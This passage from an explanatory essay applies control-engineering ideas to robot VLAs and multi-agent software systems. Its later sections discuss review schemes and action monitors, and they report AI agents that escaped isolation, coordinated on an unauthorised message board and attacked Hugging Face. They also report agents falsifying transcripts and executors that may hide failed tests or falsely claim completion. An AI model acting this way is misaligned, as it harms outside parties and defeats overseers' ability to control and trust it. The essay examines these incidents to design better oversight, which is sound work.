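Probability fusion is a variant that caps the model's influence. Most of the improvement over following old paths came from switching to the closest current path, which cut takeovers from 8.15 to 1.74 per 100 m without fusion. The rate of 8.15 is high partly because the robot made slow progress. When following old paths, it covered only about half as much ground per minute as with the planner alone, and it had only slightly more takeovers per minute.

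The robot's top speed was 0.5 m/s, so it moved less than 1.5 m while it waited for a typical answer. At 2 m/s it would cover more than 5 m in that time, and the advice would be much less useful.

### Tests with different update ratios

Liu and colleagues varied how often the slow model ran relative to the fast one on ten simulated tasks, such as closing a laptop lid and hanging up a phone. The success rate was between 75% and 79% when the slow model ran at every step, every second step or every fourth step, and 74% when it ran at every eighth. When they trained the fast model on a mixture of ratios and ran the slow one at every fourth step, the success rate rose to 82%. This last result is an average over 600 trials, and it varied by about three percentage points between repetitions. The differences between the fixed ratios are therefore hardly larger than chance variation, while the benefit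 of mixed training is clearer.

The slow model in these tests also predicts what the cameras and sensors will measure over the next four steps. The success rate was 82% with all four predicted steps and 68% with none. As with the robot planners, a prediction keeps guidance useful for longer. But these tasks are an easy test of whether old guidance still works, because the objects mostly stay still until the robot moves them.

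Zhao and colleagues tested their system on a real robot, first with both models running at the same rate, then with the slow model running 10 times a second and the fast one 20 times. The second version reduced the average time per step from 115 to 42 milliseconds. Its success rate was also higher, at 92% instead of 87% for picking up and placing objects, and 92.5% instead of 90% for loading a packaging line. If the packaging task had 40 trials, which would fit the percentages, the difference there is a single trial.

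In the popcorn kiosk, the robot had to pick up a cup, take the scoop, fill the cup and put it back on the table.

| System | Updates per second | Cup and scoop in familiar places | Cup in unfamiliar places |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 12.5 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| DuoCore-FS, slow model only | 3.3 | 11 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| DuoCore-FS, both models | 32.3 | 18 of 20 | 5 of 10 |

In familiar places, updating more than twice as often as π0 made no measurable difference. The gap in unfamiliar places is larger, but with ten trials each, two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about one time in seven. If the advantage is real, it probably comes from the slow model's guidance rather than the higher update rate. On its own, the slow model picked up the cup in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 2 of 10 for π0, but it often failed at the finer movements that followed.

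A higher update rate should help most when something moves unexpectedly. Zou and colleagues included trials in which the cup had fallen over, was upside down or had been taken away. The robot had to return to its starting position and wait, which it did in 23 of 24 trials, compared with 22 of 24 for π0. They measured how often it responded correctly but not how quickly. An experimenter could measure the benefit of speed by sliding the cup sideways while the robot reaches for it, and repeating this with different delays.

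### One network with several update rates

Sun and colleagues argue that in dual-system VLAs, the fast model works with outdated information if the slow model runs much less often, but the design saves little computing time if the slow model runs almost as often.

The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. With the 300- and 30-millisecond models from the earlier example, the average step takes 330 milliseconds at a ratio of 1, 180 at 2, 105 at 4 and 68 at 8. Even a ratio of 2 cuts the average by 45%. Two models running in parallel can save more time, as in the two-rate version of NebulaVLA.

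Sun and colleagues propose an alternative, UniFS, which is a single network whose layers update at different rates. They divide the layers of the vision-language model into five groups. The group closest to the camera images runs at every step, and the four deeper groups run every 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Each group's last result stays in memory until the group runs again.

At first, this design reduced the average success rate on LIBERO from 95.8% to 70.3%. In the two VLAs that Sun and colleagues examined, the outputs of the deeper layers changed fastest between steps, so the design was storing the information that went out of date soonest. They then reversed the order in which the action part of the network uses the layers, so that it starts with the deepest, which provide a rough plan, and finishes with the shallowest, which refine it. Success recovered to 94.3%, and additional training signals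 for each group raised it to 98.3%.

If all five groups took equally long to update, the network would do 39% of the original work on average. In practice, the average time per update fell by about half, from 36.5 to 17.8 milliseconds. But all five groups are due at once every sixteenth step, and the slowest update takes 32.6 milliseconds. A robot that needs new actions at a guaranteed rate has to allow for the slowest update, so that rate can rise by only about 12%. Staggering the groups so that no more than two are due at the same step would shorten the slowest update, though the network would need training on that schedule.

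UniFS can still rely on outdated information, because its deepest layers may use an image that is 15 steps old. This didn't seem to matter much in Sun and colleagues' tests, where little besides the robot changed the scene. In one LIBERO suite, success barely changed until the fastest group of layers updated more than 24 times as often as the slowest. On a real robot arm, UniFS picked up objects in 75% of trials and stacked them in 60%, about as well as the same network with a single update rate.

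### Does a ratio of 4 to 10 apply?

The update ratios of these systems range from 2 to about 30:

| System | Slow updates | Fast updates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NebulaVLA | 10 per second | 20 per second | 2 |
| LaST0 | Every 2, 4 or 8 steps | Every step | 2, 4 or 8 |
| Sidewalk robot | 1 request per second | 5 per second | 5 |
| UniFS, slowest group | Every 16 steps | Every step | 16 |
| DuoCore-FS | 1–3 per second | 25–30 per second | 8 to 30 |

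The rule for cascades cannot be applied to these figures because it compares closed-loop time constants, which papers on VLAs seldom report. If an arm reaches for a cup with a time constant of one second and the slow model sends three subgoals a second, each subgoal lasts only a third of the arm's time constant.

That may be harmless. If the slow model keeps choosing the same cup, the arm will reach it no matter how often the message arrives. The layers can disturb each other only if the robot's movement changes the subgoal, as in ABot-N1, where the marked point moves ahead as the robot drives.

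Suppose such a robot drives at 1 m/s and always heads for a point 3 m ahead on its path. If it turned instantly, a small sideways error would shrink with a time constant of about 3 seconds. By the 4-to-10 rule, the fast model should turn the robot to a new heading with a time constant between 0.3 and 0.75 seconds. A robot that turns more slowly may weave from side to side, even if both models update often enough.

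An engineer could measure this time constant by shifting the marked point sideways and recording how long the robot takes to complete 63% of the turn. The same test would show how close the robot gets to each subgoal. Papers on VLAs rarely prove that the fast model reaches its subgoals. They mostly report success on whole tasks, which combines the errors of both models.

Repeated trials could partly replace a proof. If the fast model came within 10 cm of its subgoal in all of 300 independent trials, an engineer could be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time. This estimate would apply only to scenes like those in the trials, whereas FaSTrack's bound holds for every path the planner may send.

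## Software agents: slow planners over fast executors

A software agent is a language model that acts by using tools. It runs a command or edits a file, reads the result and chooses the next step, and it may do this hundreds of times in one task. The strongest models are slow and expensive, and most of these steps don't need them, so many developers use a strong model to plan or advise and cheaper, faster models, called executors, to do the work.

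The layers usually exchange plain text, which people can read, unlike the internal vectors in many robots. But an instruction in words leaves more room for interpretation than a steam setpoint, and a controller can't subtract the result from it to get a numerical error.

### One task from plan to new plan

Suppose an online shop wants to replace the library that its programs use to handle dates. With one planner and four executors, the work might go as follows:

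1. The planner searches the code, finds 40 files that use the old library and divides them into four tasks.
2. Each executor receives one task, with a list of files and an instruction to run the tests afterwards.
3. Three executors report success. The fourth reports that some invoices now have the wrong date, because the two libraries treat time zones differently.
4. The planner adds a task to write one shared conversion function, then sends all four executors back to use it.

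A single agent could do the same job, but it would have to keep track of both the overall goal and the current file. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the software company Cursor considers this one reason lone agents drift during long jobs. Cursor's system divides planning and coding between planners and executors, with no overlap.

Cursor tried other designs first. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the company's experiments with hundreds of agents on one project. At first all agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, with locks to prevent two agents from taking the same task. Some agents held their locks too long or never released them, and 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems.

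Lin's team then separated planners from workers. The workers complete their tasks without coordinating with one another, and a judge model determines at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The system ran for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. This is good evidence that the agents could keep working together, but the number of lines is a poor measure of the browser's quality.

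Fixed cycles also slowed the response to problems. Cursor found that a version that planned everything at the start could go no faster than its slowest worker. Some agents working in the wrong direction also could not correct themselves until the next cycle. Lin suggests that planners should wake up when their tasks complete, which would make task completion an event trigger.

Faster executors make a plan go out of date sooner. The browser project peaked at roughly 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, while Cursor reports a peak of around 1,000 a second for its newer system. If a planner needs a minute to read the code and write a task, about 17 commits arrive meanwhile at the older rate and 60,000 at the newer one. The task may then describe code that no longer exists, so a worker should check the code's version when it makes a change. AWS's DNS Enactors did not do an equivalent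 check when making changes.

### Letting the executor ask for help

The small model can also run the whole task and call the large one only when it needs advice. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes this as the reverse of a large model delegating to small ones. The large model never uses tools. It reads the work so far and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, typically in 400 to 700 tokens (words or parts of words). The more expensive model therefore writes only a small part of the output.

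Anthropic tested the method with its models Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, of which Haiku is the cheapest and Opus the strongest. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as its advisor. Both versions attempted the same 1,266 problems, so chance can't explain the difference. Haiku with an advisor still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, but cost 85% less per task.

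On a set of 300 programming problems, Sonnet with an Opus advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. However, Sonnet alone used extended reasoning, while the pair ran without it and with an extra prompt. The comparison therefore does not isolate the advisor's effect, and some of the saving may come from the difference in setup.

The benefit also depends on when the executor asks. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the documentation for developers, reports how success changed under different rules:

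| Rule | Executor and task | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder at the second turn if the executor has not yet asked | Haiku | About +7 points |
| Same reminder | Sonnet | No measurable change |
| Same reminder | Opus | Slightly lower |
| Same reminder, where the first call normally comes at turn 7 or later | Not specified | −3 to −4 points |
| Prompt that requires a call before the first change to a file | Haiku, programming | About +7.5 points |
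| Similar prompt | Haiku, web research | About −4 points |

If the reminder comes before the executor has read the problem, the advisor has little information to work with, and the early call may replace a better-informed one later. Anthropic recommends a first call after the executor has read a few files but before it starts any real work, another when it is stuck, and a last one before it declares the task finished. These figures come from Anthropic's own tests, mostly internal ones, and the company sells both the executor and the advisor.

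### How often to replan

More frequent planning can make an agent less successful. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) tested agents that had to find their way to a target through a network of connected points. Agents that planned at every step used more tokens, turned back more often and reached the target less often than those that planned less frequently. Agents that never planned also turned back often.

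Constant replanning can waste steps. Suppose an agent stands midway between two equally good exits, each five steps away. If it chooses one and keeps to that plan, it leaves in five steps. If it replans before every step, and each plan is equally likely to choose either exit, it needs 25 steps on average. Switching too often between two stable controllers is a similar problem.

*PilotRL* (2025) found the opposite in BabyAI, a simulated world in which an agent follows simple instructions. Success fell by about 15% when the planner updated every five steps instead of every step. Runs averaged 18.2 steps when it updated every two steps and 24.5 when it updated every five. However, the model had been trained with a new plan at every step, not at these longer intervals. Whether frequent replanning helps or hurts probably depends on whether each new plan builds on the last one or the planner keeps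 changing direction.

A trigger can avoid much of this trade-off. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested an agent that works with a partner and replans only when the partner's behaviour contradicts what the agent expected. In one setting, the rules compared as follows:

| When the agent replans | Replans per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's behaviour is surprising | 2.0 | 1,533 |
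| At fixed intervals | 43 | 1,490 |
| A task finishes or a held item changes | 169 | 1,510 |
| Another language model recommends it | 119 | 1,480 |

The rewards differ by less than 4%, so the main benefit was less planning. Some of the other triggers led to higher rewards in individual settings, but none did so consistently. This trigger suits the task unusually well because the partner's behaviour is what makes a plan outdated. An agent working alone would need a different measure of surprise.

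Replanning also tends to slow down as a task goes on, because the planner's prompt grows with each new action, failure record and message from another agent. Plans are therefore more out of date when they take effect, even if the update interval is fixed. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) proposes a controller called BRACE, which decides whether to call the planner. It gives each call a token limit and a deadline that includes the time spent shortening the prompt.

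### Four ways to review an agent's work

Replanning corrects an inefficient plan, but harmful actions may need a reviewer with the power to stop the agent. The reviewer can be a person or another model. Suppose a group of agents takes r actions a minute, a review starts every T minutes and each decision takes D minutes. If an agent goes wrong just after one review has started, the next review stops it only after

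r(T + D)

further actions by the group. This is the plan-age bound for robots, with actions in place of metres.

In the table, each agent takes one action every ten seconds, or six a minute.

| Review scheme | Assumptions | One agent | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | Each action waits for approval | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed intervals | Review every 10 minutes, 5 minutes to decide | 90 | 9,000 |
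| On a trigger | 1 minute to detect a problem, 5 minutes to decide | 36 | 3,600 |
| Spending limit | Approval for every $5, at 2 cents an action | 250 | 250 with a shared limit, 25,000 with separate ones |

Reviewing every action prevents any from running without a decision, but it slows the agents. An agent that takes an action every ten seconds would take one only every 40 seconds if a person needed 30 seconds to approve each. A hundred such agents would keep at least 75 reviewers busy, before allowing for queues. A model that reviews each action in two seconds would slow the agents by only a sixth. Many developers no longer check each change by hand. According to Cursor figures in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month.

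Event-triggered review lets fewer actions through than review at fixed intervals, but only if the trigger fires. It therefore needs scheduled reviews as a backup, as in a robot's planner.

A spending limit is a useful safeguard when executors speed up, because it stops the agents after the same number of actions however fast they work or however long the reviewer takes. Its weakness is that deleting a customer database may cost the same two cents as reading a file. Permission limits cover this case by requiring approval for particular kinds of action, such as deleting data or making a payment, however little they cost.

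### Checking a whole sequence of actions

A series of permitted actions can have a forbidden result. An agent may be allowed to read a customer list, compress files and send email, but not to email the list to a stranger. A reviewer who sees one action at a time could approve all three steps.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model designed to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access. It then added a monitor that checks the entire sequence of actions for signs that the model is crossing a boundary set by the user or the company. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

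To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company gives no counts or rate of false alarms. One missed action was a command to stop every process the agent had permission to stop, but it timed out. The low rating may therefore reflect the lucky outcome more than the risk.

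OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. A monitor that reads whole sequences takes longer as they grow, so it works best above a faster check on individual high-risk actions.

### Eleven days to a useful alarm

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it connected its own agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI gives the following dates in its technical report of August 2026:

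| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A first alert leads to an investigation, but on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders take an affected service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | The activity that leads to the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise part of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
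| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that links its agents to the attack |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 500 messages and files an hour on average. Over 50 agents had joined in within a few hours of the first message.

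The useful alarm came 11 days after the activity began and six days after the attack ended. More frequent reviews alone might not have helped, because the alerts of 27 June and 5 July came in time. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' communication or realise its significance at the time. The triggers fired, but the slow layer made the wrong decision or lacked the information to make a better one.

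OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work, whereas on 27 June the evaluation continued. In that hour, 1,200 agents each taking six actions a minute could still take 432,000 actions, so the agents need permission limits as well as these response targets.

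OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, its auto-review system, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. It had focused its earlier monitoring on internal programming work and given less attention to evaluations like this one.

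### What does not carry over from control engineering

A temperature loop gets closer to its setpoint over time, but nobody has shown that a language-model executor gets closer to its instruction in the same way. OpenAI found that its long-running models became worse at remembering instructions as runs went on. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the unauthorised message board. Waiting longer for such an executor to settle may therefore take it further from its instruction, and there is no time constant to which the 4-to-10 rule can be applied.

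The best available remedy is to give executors short tasks and restart them regularly. Lin reports that his team still needs periodic fresh starts to prevent drift, but he gives no comparison with runs that lacked them. OpenAI says that training its model to remember instructions kept it within bounds for longer, but gives no figures. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the system prompt and software of its programming product also cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. These measures make failure less likely but don't limit how far an executor can stray.

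Tracking error is also hard to measure in text. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared agents' plans for using websites with plans written by people. After the agents explored the sites and replanned, perfect matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, but the agents completed more of their subgoals. A trigger based on similarity to the human plan would have registered this improvement as a decline.

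Part of the problem is that the same step can be worded in many ways. In the same study, 84.6% of the steps in plans written in PDDL, a formal planning language, matched the human plans after replanning, against 65.0% for plans in ordinary English. But replanning reduced the share of PDDL plans that matched perfectly, from 67.7% to 59.0%. Checking results is therefore usually better than comparing plans. In the online shop, tests can show whether invoices have the right date, whatever the executor wrote about them. But tests cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. Lin describes a change to Cursor's own code that passed the early automatic checks after more than three weeks of work but still needed careful review.

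In most of these systems, the executor writes the report that the planner reads. A flow meter can fail, but an executor also chooses what to report. It may leave out a failed test or claim to have finished when it hasn't, and a trigger that relies on the report then won't fire.

When the executor calls Anthropic's advisor tool, Anthropic's server forwards the full transcript to the advisor, including every tool result, so the executor doesn't need to write a separate report. The server ignores anything the executor adds to the call. The executor still chooses when to ask, and it carries on without advice if the transcript is too long or the call times out. That is reasonable for an optional adviser, but if a safety monitor fails, the work should stop, just as a spring closes a plant's shutdown valve when power is lost.

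Even a full transcript may be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, so the two findings may concern different records. The safest remedy is to measure effects outside the executor's control, such as network traffic or changes to an account. This kind of monitoring produced all three of OpenAI's alerts.

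Finally, executors can influence one another. Reviewers can estimate the risk from 1,000 independent agents by checking a sample of them, but agents that share messages may all go wrong together. METR took a random sample of 30 agents from the incident and found that nine had received assignments, directly or through other agents, from the same agent. The agents' problems also had a common source, the 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

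Hundreds of Cursor's separate workers can change the same code with few conflicts. This is evidence that the arrangement is productive, but not that the agents would stay separate if they found another way to communicate. OpenAI had also intended its agents to work separately. A fleet of executors therefore needs limits and triggers that apply to the whole group, such as a shared budget or an alarm when many agents contact the same service. OpenAI is building tools to stop every evaluation of a given type at once. Ending a run when an agent stops making progress might also help, because the agents with impossible tasks sent much of the traffic.
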